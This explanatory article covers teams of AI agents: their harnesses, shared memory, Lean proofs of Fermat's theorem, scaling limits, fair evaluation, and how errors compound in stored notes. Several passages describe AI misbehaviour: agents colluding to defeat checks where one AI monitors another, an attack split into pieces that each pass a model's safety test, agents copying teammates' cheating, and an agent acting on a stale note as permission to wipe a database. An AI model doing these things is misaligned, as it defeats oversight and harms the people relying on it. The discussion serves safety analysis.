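# Long-running teams of AI agents that share knowledge: safety and evaluation

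## What a long-running team of AI agents is

A team of AI agents is a group of AI models that work on one project and can affect one another's work. Each agent is a model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, running in a loop with tools. It reads about its situation, takes a step (a command, an edit to a file, a message), reads the result and repeats. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each answer, an agent keeps working, sometimes for hours. A team can continue for weeks, long after the agents that began the work have stopped.

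Such teams have grown quickly. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the charity AI Digest, began with four agents in April 2025 and had more than 15 by June 2026, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Teams are attractive because several agents can work on different problems at once, and some can specialise. But the agents have to avoid interfering with one another, and each has to rely on work that it did not do and usually has not read.

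### The parts of a team

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot click a button or run a program on its own. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies instructions, tools, memory, and limits on what the agent may do. In the AI Village, each turn of the loop begins when the harness sends the model a prompt describing its situation. The model replies with a choice from a menu of tools, for instance to type text, click a point on the screen or post to the group chat. The harness carries out that choice on the agent's own computer, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt. An agent's transcript is the log of its reasoning, messages and actions. AI Digest has released more than a year of Village transcripts to researchers.

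Every prompt has to fit into the model's context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure that text in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes, and they also use tokens to measure effort. Hours of work produce far more text than one window can hold, so after every 40 actions the Village's harness encourages an agent to write down whatever it wants to keep. The agent then starts a new session with only those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them, and some information gets lost. Binksmith mentions agents that leave out the fact that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. Another agent may remind them, or they can query a tool that searches the Village's history.

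No agent's context window holds a whole project, so the team keeps the project in a shared record, which is anything several agents can read and write, such as a code repository, a forum, a database or a message board. The shared record remains after an agent's session ends and its context is gone. Some of the record is useful only briefly, like a chat message about who is working on what. The part that agents keep and retrieve for later tasks is the team's shared memory.

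The Village's agents are peers, meaning that none of them has a fixed place in an order of command. AI Digest gives them a goal, such as organising a park cleanup or competing to sell merchandise, and mostly leaves them to it. In the first nine months they pursued 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

Peers can also build something large. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C programming language into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a very simple harness. There was no lead agent, although a few agents had standing jobs such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. Each session began in a fresh environment with no context from earlier ones, so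 Carlini instructed the agents to keep detailed progress files. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file into a shared folder in Git, a system that tracks versions of shared files. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build a working copy of the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran inefficiently, and new features often broke old ones.

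The work went smoothly while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini fixed this with a new test. It compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the team's own compiler, so each agent had different bugs to find.

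A team can also have a chain of command, in which a lead agent assigns work and helper agents carry it out. Anthropic used this arrangement in the larger of its two projects on Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which took 129 pages. Anthropic's two teams had to write a version of the known proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This is hard because a proof for human readers skips the obvious parts and relies on centuries of earlier results, most of which nobody had yet written in Lean.

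Lean suits teamwork unusually well because once it has accepted a proof, any agent can use the result without rereading the argument or trusting whoever wrote it. But Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement, which may lack a condition or mean something other than what the mathematician intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their originals.

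The first project succeeded only after several failures. Anthropic reports that in the early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The remedy was Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now a researcher at Anthropic, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, describes its core as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

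A smaller theorem shows how the tree works. Picture a cube in n dimensions, with 2ⁿ corners, and choose any 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of them, one more than half. The theorem says that some chosen corner has at least √n neighbours among the chosen ones. Its proof uses a table of numbers (a matrix) that records which corners are neighbours, and needs three smaller results:

- The full matrix has only two eigenvalues, which are characteristic numbers of a matrix: √n and −√n, each occurring 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
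- If one keeps only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- The largest eigenvalue of the reduced matrix cannot exceed the greatest number of neighbours that any chosen corner has.

Together, these three results imply the theorem. On Prove2Me, an agent can post the step that derives the theorem from them before anyone has proved them. Each result then becomes an open task that another agent can take up without touching the main theorem, and when the last one is proved, the platform marks the main theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a change in wording cannot break a proof that relies on it. Agents can also post disproofs. During work on this theorem, one agent relied on a statement that a second agent then showed to be false. The first agent posted a new version with the missing condition, and the corrected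 statement completed that branch of the proof.

The platform changed three things for the Fermat team. Agents could look at the graph to see which proofs to attempt next, which helped with the loss of memory between sessions. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so Lean had far less to recheck after each change and agents did not have to edit the same files. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for a result before proving it again. These changes were introduced together, so it is impossible to tell from this project which of them rescued it.

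The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September. Dozens of agents used about 6 billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng occasionally set priorities ("Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority"). Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent found that the proof of a lemma, a smaller result on the way to the main one, depended on a deep theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Another agent had estimated that the lemma would take a few days.

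Anthropic then tested whether a team could do this with ordinary tools and no researcher in charge. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run with one lead and 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with no internet access and under automatic monitoring. Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, the last of which was Fermat's theorem itself. Git held the Lean files, and a shared database held instructions, tasks and notes. The lead was told to split the problem into parts and assign them.

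A helper would prove and share one of the 59 intermediate statements roughly as follows. It first claims the statement in the database so that other agents can see it is taken. The helper writes a proof on its own branch, a private copy of the project's files, and runs Lean. If Lean reports an error, the message goes into the helper's context and the helper tries again. Once the proof passes, the helper asks to merge it into the main branch, the shared copy, and an automatic grader checks it there. The helper then logs the work as finished, perhaps with a note for others. Another agent, stuck on a later statement that needs this result, finds the entry, fetches the current main branch and cites the result by name in its own proof. The two agents may never exchange a message, and by then the first agent's context may contain entirely different work.

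The team finished in 28.7 hours.

| | First project | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of statements | Git repository and database |
| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
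| Starting material | One-line goal and public Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 lemmas from the first project, and Lean's main public library |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | About one-seventh as much |

The two runs cannot show whether the ninefold gain in speed came from having more agents, because the second team also had a newer model and a different harness, and it started with 47 lemmas that the first team had had to prove. The list of statements probably helped a good deal as well, since it divided the problem into stages in advance, whereas the agents in the first project wrote their own intermediate statements. Chen and colleagues have the same problem with their own figures. On Prove2Me, six agents formalised a textbook in about 151,000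 lines, while an earlier project with an older model used 30,000 agents for a comparable 130,000. The difference could come from the platform or the better models, and Chen and colleagues say that only a test with the same model in different harnesses could separate the two.

The second run shows only that a team can finish a project of this size with general-purpose tools and nobody directing it if it has a good list of intermediate goals and a reliable automatic check. Most projects lack a check as good as Lean.

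### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such systems by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In one clear case, Carlini's 16 agents overwrote one another's fixes. Hammond and colleagues produced another case by training one model on American driving rules, which require a car to move right for an ambulance, and a second model on rules that require it to move left. Each rule was sound on its own, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

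In conflict, the agents' goals differ but overlap, and they reach a result that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. For example, language models that share a simulated lake may each take too many fish until none are left.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually done in secret and harmful to someone else. In the standard example, German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, and profit margins then rose by 28% where two stations competed.

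Miscoordination is the first failure to expect in a team that works for one owner on one project. Hammond and colleagues think it will tend to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' objectives and may get worse as the agents become more capable. Collusion can matter even inside a single owner's team, because many safety schemes have one AI system check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate.

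The classification sorts failures by the agents' goals, so it leaves out the many failures that plain error can cause in a team. A mistake can pass from one agent to the next, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, which is called a correlated failure. Hammond and colleagues treat these separately, as risk factors that can operate whatever the agents' goals are.

They also argue that a team of safe agents can still be unsafe. Developers mostly work on alignment, which means getting a single AI system to do what the person or organisation it serves wants. On this view, even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce a disastrous result, because the result depends on how their actions combine. Small faults that do no harm in one agent can add up across many. A dangerous job can also be split into harmless-looking pieces. An attacker who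 wants to break into a computer network can give each step to a different model, and every model may pass its own safety test because none has the whole attack in its context.

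## How a team divides its work, and how to measure what the team adds

Some jobs break into pieces that agents can do in any order, like the separate failing tests in Carlini's compiler project. In other jobs, each step needs the result of the step before, so a second agent can only wait. Most projects contain some of both, and the steps that must happen in sequence limit how fast any team can finish.

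### How much faster a team can be

Engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that one agent would need one unit of time for a whole job, and that a share s of the job is sequential. A team of N agents still spends s on that share but divides up the rest, so it needs s + (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

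S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work is sequential, 1,000 agents need 0.05 + 0.00095 of the time one agent would take, a speed-up of about 20. A team of 100 already reaches about 17. No team can exceed 20, because adding agents doesn't shorten the sequential 5%.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) measured how much faster a team of agents ran machine-learning experiments when the team stayed the same but had more chips. Each experiment trained a small language model for a few minutes on a GPU (the type of chip used for AI). An experiment took 9.7 minutes on average with one chip, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, so the speed-ups were 1.52 and 2.18. By Amdahl's formula, these figures imply that about 30% of the one-chip time did not shrink as chips were added, and that no number of chips would make the team much more than three times as fast. The agents spent most of that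 fixed time reasoning about each experiment.

For a team of agents, Amdahl's law is optimistic, because it assumes that coordination is free. Agents have to read one another's messages, and reading costs tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the cost of a debate, in which K agents answer the same question, read all the other answers and then answer again, for T rounds in total. Measured in single answers, the debate costs

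KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in one prompt and reply. If r is one half, five agents debating for two rounds cost as much as 20 single answers. Thirty agents cost as much as 495, and 435 of those pay for reading. The team is six times as large and the bill is 25 times as large. The second Fermat team, with its 1,000 agents, avoided most of this cost because an agent looked up only the results it needed.

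### Why some tasks reward numbers

A team may also produce a better result than one agent, depending on how its members' contributions combine. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses a classification that the psychologist Ivan Steiner developed for human groups in 1972.

| Task type | How contributions combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | They add up | Listing as many ideas as possible |
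| Disjunctive | One correct answer is enough, if the team recognises it | A mathematics problem |
| Compensatory | The team averages its estimates | Forecasting |
| Conjunctive | The result is only as good as the weakest part | A chain of steps that must all work |
| Discretionary | The team chooses how to combine them | Open-ended work with an agent as judge |

A team's chance of success depends heavily on whether the task needs just one agent to succeed or every part to work. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 agents will solve it (1 − 0.9³⁰). But if a product needs 30 parts and each part independently has a 99% chance of working, the whole product has only a 74% chance of working (0.99³⁰).

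Copies of one model are far from independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time. If 30 agents each had an independent 34% chance on every problem, at least one would almost always be right. But at least one agent was right on only 54% of the problems, because the copies tended to fail on the same ones. When the agents voted, the team did hardly better than a single agent, because a vote among copies picks the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

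When agents could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy rose by 26.5 percentage points with one peer and 26.6 with 29, so the number of peers made little difference. Part of the gain probably came from the chance to reason, because the prompt asked for an answer before any reasoning and revision gave most of the models their first chance to do it. A single agent with five times the tokens improved by 12.4 points.

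Averaging rough numerical estimates across copies of the model cut the error by only about 6%, because most of the error was a bias that all the copies shared.

### Searching for software flaws

Searching software for security flaws is an almost purely additive task. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can still find theirs, and every new find counts. The usual method is to point each agent at its own piece of code and let it work alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared this method with having agents work as a team.

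Forty-five agents received the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The team, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents running the same model found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

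The team found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it also used four times as many tokens. The team used about 102,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used 310,000, so the team found about three times as many flaws per token.

The two groups also searched different places. The researchers had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the team could search wherever it expected to find flaws most easily. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those directories.

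| Comparison | Team | Independent agents | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 times |
| Tokens per flaw, all code | 102,000 | 310,000 | 3 times |
| Tokens per flaw, core directories only | About 203,000 | 310,000 | 1.5 times |

The last row understates the team's efficiency on the core code, because it includes all the tokens that the team spent elsewhere. On the other hand, 21 is a small number of finds. If flaws turn up by chance, the same search could plausibly have found between 13 and 32, and 32 would have brought the independent agents level with the team. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on the core code. Anderson interprets the result the same way in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

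Between them, the team and the independent agents found 275 flaws, only 12 of which appeared on both lists. The independent agents found nine that the team missed.

None of these comparisons shows whether the agents did better because they could talk to one another. Testing that would require another group of 45 agents with the same prompt, the same 27 million tokens and the same freedom to look anywhere, but no forum. The team's agents did build tools for themselves and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which a fixed assignment rules out. Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to beat independent search in future.

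Anderson thinks a real attack would already gain more from a team than this search did. An agent can find a flaw in one piece of code by reading only that piece. But an attack often needs a chain of flaws, and an agent that has found one kind can ask the others to check their own sections for it. Working in parallel also lets attackers do more before the defenders respond.

### Building a game

Agents in the flaw search hardly depended on one another. To study a project in which agents would rely on each other, Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository.

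The researchers tried five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form groups and work together. Another specified the groups, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and required the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling.

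Anthropic used two measures of how the agents worked together. One is the merge fraction, the share of pull requests (requests to merge a change into the main copy) that the team had merged by the end. A team that opens 50 pull requests and merges 40 scores 0.8.

The code-sharing score measures how much an agent works on files that other agents also write. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across its files that gives more weight to the files where it wrote more.

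Suppose that an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 20 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first file and 80% of the second, so the score is

(90 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.80) / (90 + 20) = 0.23

An agent that never touches a shared file scores 0. One that adds five lines to each of many 100-line files scores 0.95. The weighting keeps a trivial edit from raising the score much. An agent that wrote all of one file and two lines of another agent's file scores 0.02, whereas a plain average would give it 0.49. Anthropic reports the median agent's score for each team.

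With the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fraction of pull requests merged fell steeply as the teams grew. Teams of 80 opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and closed few of them. The agents edited the same files, their changes conflicted, and they abandoned the work.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of the pull requests they opened, but only because they hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all its code in its own files, so there was little for its changes to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge fraction with a relatively high code-sharing score.

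Neither metric measures the quality of the product, so the results don't show that Sonnet 5 makes the best team member, and its games were poor too. Teams can also raise the merge fraction by merging carelessly. A low code-sharing score isn't necessarily bad either. Separate files helped the first Fermat team because a Lean statement specifies exactly what each piece has to supply. A game has no such specification, so if every agent stays in its own files, nobody makes the pieces fit together.

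### What controlled studies find

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of a team's structure. They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and task, keeping the tools and prompts the same and capping a team's total steps at the same number as a single agent's. Teams had at most four agents. In one structure, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. In another, a lead directed them. In a third, peers debated one another, and in a fourth, a lead directed helpers who could also message one another.

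On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a lead succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative gain of 81%. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the video game Minecraft, every team structure did worse than a single agent. The team whose members worked alone did worst, succeeding 17.0% of the time compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70%. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was almost zero.

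The transcripts show why the results on the two tasks were so different. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the material into place and crafts the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs used part of the team's budget but added nothing, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. In the financial task, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the lead then combined useful findings from each.

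Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because the remaining room for improvement is too small to offset the coordination overhead. This threshold is less certain than it sounds, because it is a ratio of two fitted coefficients and the numerator is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their data also contain exceptions to the rule. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and a team of peers reached 66%. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34% of the time, and adding a lead lowered that to 28%.

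Their full statistical model is better at ranking team structures than at predicting how well they perform. It picked the best structure in 87% of held-out cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The strongest AI models used to fit it were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The game experiment suggests that the ability to coordinate varies a good deal between models.

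Gao and colleagues' AutoScientists tests a longer-running team of nine agents with no lead. Three analysts propose experiments and the other six agents run them. All nine read a shared log of results, including a list of dead ends, and criticise proposals on a forum before using computing time on them. The agents group themselves by research direction and regroup when progress stalls.

The team was compared with a single agent that had the same model and the same number of experiments. On the task of improving a small language model's training, the team took 34 experiments to reach a quality that the single agent reached after 65. When both then started from the team's best program, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

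Regrouping seems to account for part of this. Gao and colleagues gave another team the same starting groups and ideas but did not let it regroup, and that team did worse by more than the usual variation between runs. This is some evidence against fixing the division of work at the start, at least in research, where nobody knows in advance which directions will succeed.

The team used more tokens than the single agent because the researchers matched the two on experiments, not tokens. That comparison is right for someone whose main expense is computing time for experiments, but it does not show that a team is the best use of a given number of tokens.

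Gao and colleagues also varied the team's size. The table shows three of their tasks: predicting a drug's side effect on the heart, predicting how strongly variants of a virus protein bind to human cells, and improving the language model.

| Task (and direction of a better score) | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart side effect (higher) | 0.780 | 0.803 | **0.867** | 0.843 |
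| Protein binding (higher) | **0.874** | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Language model (lower) | **0.9777** | 0.9778 | **0.9777** | 0.9821 |

Fourteen agents was never the best team size, and on protein binding a team that large did worse than a single agent, which scored 0.593. Most results come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the drop on protein binding is too large to dismiss. Gao and colleagues suggest watching for signs that a team has grown too big, such as duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends, and more messages without more progress.

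*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also supports using a fairly small team. In its tests of application development, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This measures only token use, so a larger team might still be worth the extra tokens if it finished sooner or built something better.

### What a fair capability test needs

A capability test measures what a team can do when it tries. Measuring how the team tends to behave when left to itself requires different tests. The experiments above show that a capability test can easily overestimate or underestimate a team's ability.

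The most common mistake in measuring what a team adds is to compare it with one agent that gets a single attempt. Ten agents make at least ten attempts, and one agent would also do better with ten attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and a stronger single-agent baseline, which combined several attempts, was also available. The team's advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline in 53 of the 123 comparisons.

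In one of the nine studies, debate made five agents' answers worse. On average, a simple vote over their first answers, before any agent had read another's, scored 74.7%, while the agents scored 71.5% after debating. Debate appeared to add 4.5 points only when compared with a single attempt, which scored 67.0%.

So a fair test gives the team and the single agent the same budget. Tokens are the natural unit, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi would also record reasoning tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts and the number of calls to outside tools. Evaluators can rarely match all six, so they should decide which ones matter before seeing the results. Even when the budgets don't match exactly, the team has a real advantage if it beats a single agent that used at least as much as the team did, and no advantage over that agent if it fails to beat one that used no more.

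Much of this evidence comes from short questions on which every agent has the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages in that setting cannot add any information about the answer; they can only prompt more thinking. In a long-running team, one agent has read files or run tests that the others have not, so the weak results for debate should not be taken as evidence against such teams.

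The single-agent baseline should also be the strongest one available. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, set an unusually high bar. Their team combined three different models, and on five sets of mathematics and physics problems they compared it with several alternatives:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8% |
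| Ordinary debate among the three models | 52.7% |
| Three copies of one model using the team's strategies | 56.0% |
| One model playing every role, with about the team's total budget | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the three members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| The team | 66.7% |

The perfect-choice baseline counts a problem as solved if any member solves it alone. The team scored higher than this baseline, so some of its correct answers must have come from the discussion. In one case, all three models began with a wrong answer. One had the right idea but had miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the correction. The comparison somewhat favors the team, which made many more attempts than the three members did separately. The model that played every role is a fairer comparison, and the team still beat it by eight points.

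The improvement came from searching for good ways of working together. The team began with two rounds of debate and a vote. One of the models then read transcripts of the team's attempts at 15 training problems and proposed changes to who should speak, when and in what role. The researchers kept up to ten of the best strategies and used them unchanged on new problems. An ordinary debate scored 52.7%, so an evaluator who tried only that would have underestimated what the same three models could do by 14 points.

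This matters most when the purpose of the test is safety. If an evaluator spends an afternoon on the team's design and an attacker spends a month, the test will understate the danger. For a fair test, evaluators therefore need to put serious effort into the design and report how much. If they want to know whether a team beats a single agent, they should run a similar search for the single agent. Pappu and colleagues did not do this, and their single model instead replayed strategies that the search had found for the team.

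The advantage also depended on the task. On questions of knowledge and logic, a second team scored 72.8%, compared with 72.1% for one model playing every role. The team produced at least one correct answer on 88% of the questions but often failed to pick it. Across eight sets of problems, the teams gained most where other models could reliably tell correct from incorrect reasoning. A test should therefore cover several kinds of task, including some with answers that are hard to check.

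Finally, a test needs several team sizes, because a small team's score is a poor and possibly too optimistic guide to a large team's. The amount of reading can grow with the square of the number of agents, and some failures barely appear in small groups. For example, teams running Sonnet 4.6 merged far more of their work with 10 agents than with 80. On protein binding, 14 agents did worse than one, which nobody would have guessed from the results with two and four agents.

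A small team's score may also underestimate what a larger team can do. Four agents cannot both search 15 software projects and develop specialists in several kinds of flaw. A discovery that one agent in a hundred might make is unlikely in a team of four but almost certain in a team of 1,000, where every agent can then learn of it through a shared record. For an evaluator concerned about dangerous abilities, underestimating a team is a more serious error than overestimating it.

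Nobody has yet run controlled comparisons with teams as large as those now in use. Kim and colleagues tested up to four agents, Gao and colleagues up to 14, and Fortuna and Bertalanič up to 30. Anthropic's game experiment included up to 80, while the second Fermat team had 1,000. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent tests in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

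## Shared memory and how its errors build up

Mistakes can spread through a shared record as easily as discoveries do. Lean protected the Fermat teams from faulty proofs, but most shared memory is ordinary prose, such as notes on what an agent tried or what a customer wants, and no program can check whether it is true. A later agent usually reads these notes without the evidence behind them. Agents can also copy habits from the record, including their teammates' cheating, but factual errors alone can do a lot of harm.

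Stored items can authorise actions as well as inform them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a saved credential may keep granting access long after its owner wanted it to lapse. An agent may also repeat a procedure that worked once, even though it does not fit the new situation. In the 435 works the paper maps, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to controlling, repairing or deleting it.

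### The life of a stored item

Suppose an operator tells one agent that the team has permission to wipe the test database until Friday, and the agent writes this down for the others. Something could go wrong at every step, from writing the note to acting on it.

| Step | What can go wrong | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | False entry | The agent names the wrong database |
| Summarising | Lost qualification | A summary drops "until Friday" |
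| Indexing | Wrong label | The agent files the note under databases in general |
| Retrieving | Right note, wrong context or wrong reader | An agent on another project finds it and applies it there |
| Acting | Misplaced authority | An agent treats the note as permission and does not ask |
| Updating | Stale fact | The operator withdraws permission, but the old note stays active |
| Deleting | Surviving copy | The agent deletes the note, but the summary remains |

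A false note in memory may do no harm until an agent retrieves it weeks later. Because the cause and the harm often occur at different steps, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyses memory as a life cycle. A test that covers only one session cannot capture both the writing of the note and the harm it causes weeks later.

### Writing and summarising

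Measuring how often agents write bad notes requires knowing the truth in advance. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) had a program invent the lives of fictional users, fact by fact, and then had a language model turn the facts into chats and emails. Memory systems read these, and Spencer compared what they stored with the original facts.

A system that extracted facts in a single pass stored 74.6% of them correctly and made 8.5 errors per memory. A system that first distilled the material and then edited it stored 84.5% correctly and made 4.0 errors per memory, but used about 4.6 times as many tokens to write to memory. Later answers were wrong 24.2% of the time when they depended on a fact that was distorted or missing in memory, compared with 1.6% when the fact was stored correctly.

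The bad notes may not have caused all those wrong answers. Some facts may be both hard to store and hard to answer questions about, and the same model graded both the notes and the answers.

Summaries add errors of their own. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that had read two emails granting severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. Its memory condensed them into "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

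Doubt can disappear in the same way. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mao and colleagues tested agents in a new session after a user had made a claim in an earlier one. The agents' notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

### How errors compound

Agents write new notes partly from old ones, so one error can have descendants. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement.

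Suppose that each new note is wrong afresh with probability e. Otherwise, with probability d, the agent builds it on one earlier note and inherits any error there. If x is the long-run share of notes that are wrong, a new note is wrong with probability e + (1 − e)dx. In the long run this must equal x, which gives

x = e / (1 − d(1 − e))

With e = 2% and d = 80%, the long-run share of wrong notes, x, is 0.02/0.216, or about 9%. The team makes a fresh mistake in only one note in 50, but about one note in 11 ends up wrong. The share rises slowly. If agents choose the earlier notes at random, it is expected to be about 6% after 100 notes and 7.5% after 1,000. The long-run share also depends heavily on how much agents reuse earlier notes, and is 29% when d = 95%.

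Suppose a check discards half of the wrong notes as agents write them. Before the check, a share y = 0.02 + 0.784x of new notes is wrong. After it, the share among the surviving notes is (y/2)/(1 − y/2). Setting this equal to x gives a long-run share of about 1.7%. The check lowers the long-run share of wrong notes by more than four-fifths, even though it catches only half of them, because agents can't base new notes on discarded ones. A single later clean-up is much less effective. If the team let the share reach 9% and then removed half of the wrong notes, about 5% of the remaining notes would be wrong, and the share would start to rise again.

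The model's most fragile assumption is that a note builds on only one other. If agents always combined two earlier notes when they built on old work, and an error in either spoiled the result, the same e and d would give a long-run share of about 76%. On the other hand, an agent may notice and correct a contradiction, or use only the sound part of a faulty note. The model also omits facts that go out of date and good notes that the check discards by mistake. And if the writer and the checker are copies of one AI model, the check may miss exactly the errors that the writer tends to make.

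There is some direct evidence that errors carry over into knowledge later derived from them. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent distilled its experience into reusable procedures over several rounds. Removing the harmful original procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, though still not all.

### The right note in the wrong context

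Many memory systems search by similarity. A model converts each note into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the search returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. But a close match can still be out of date or belong to somebody else.

In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a relevant note, which could help answer a query, and an admissible one, which the agent may use for that query. In one case, a user asked which ingredients Monica had chosen at the market, and the search returned another person's market notes. In another, a user needed a departure date for an out-of-office reply. The memory held the date 7 March and a later message that the original flight on 14 March was going ahead, so the agent should have ignored 7 March. But an agent that has to describe how someone's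 medication schedule changed needs the outdated entries. Whether a note is admissible depends on the query, so marking each note once as valid or invalid is not enough.

The simplest remedy is to search only notes with the right owner's label. On 3,767 queries from two public test sets, this raised the share of needed notes among the top 20 results from 43% to 53%. In searches that found at least 80% of the needed notes, the filter also removed all notes belonging to other owners, which had made up 8% of the results up to the 80% point. Part of this improvement was guaranteed because every needed note in these tests carried the correct label. Removing or swapping a fifth of the labels eliminated the filter's consistent advantage.

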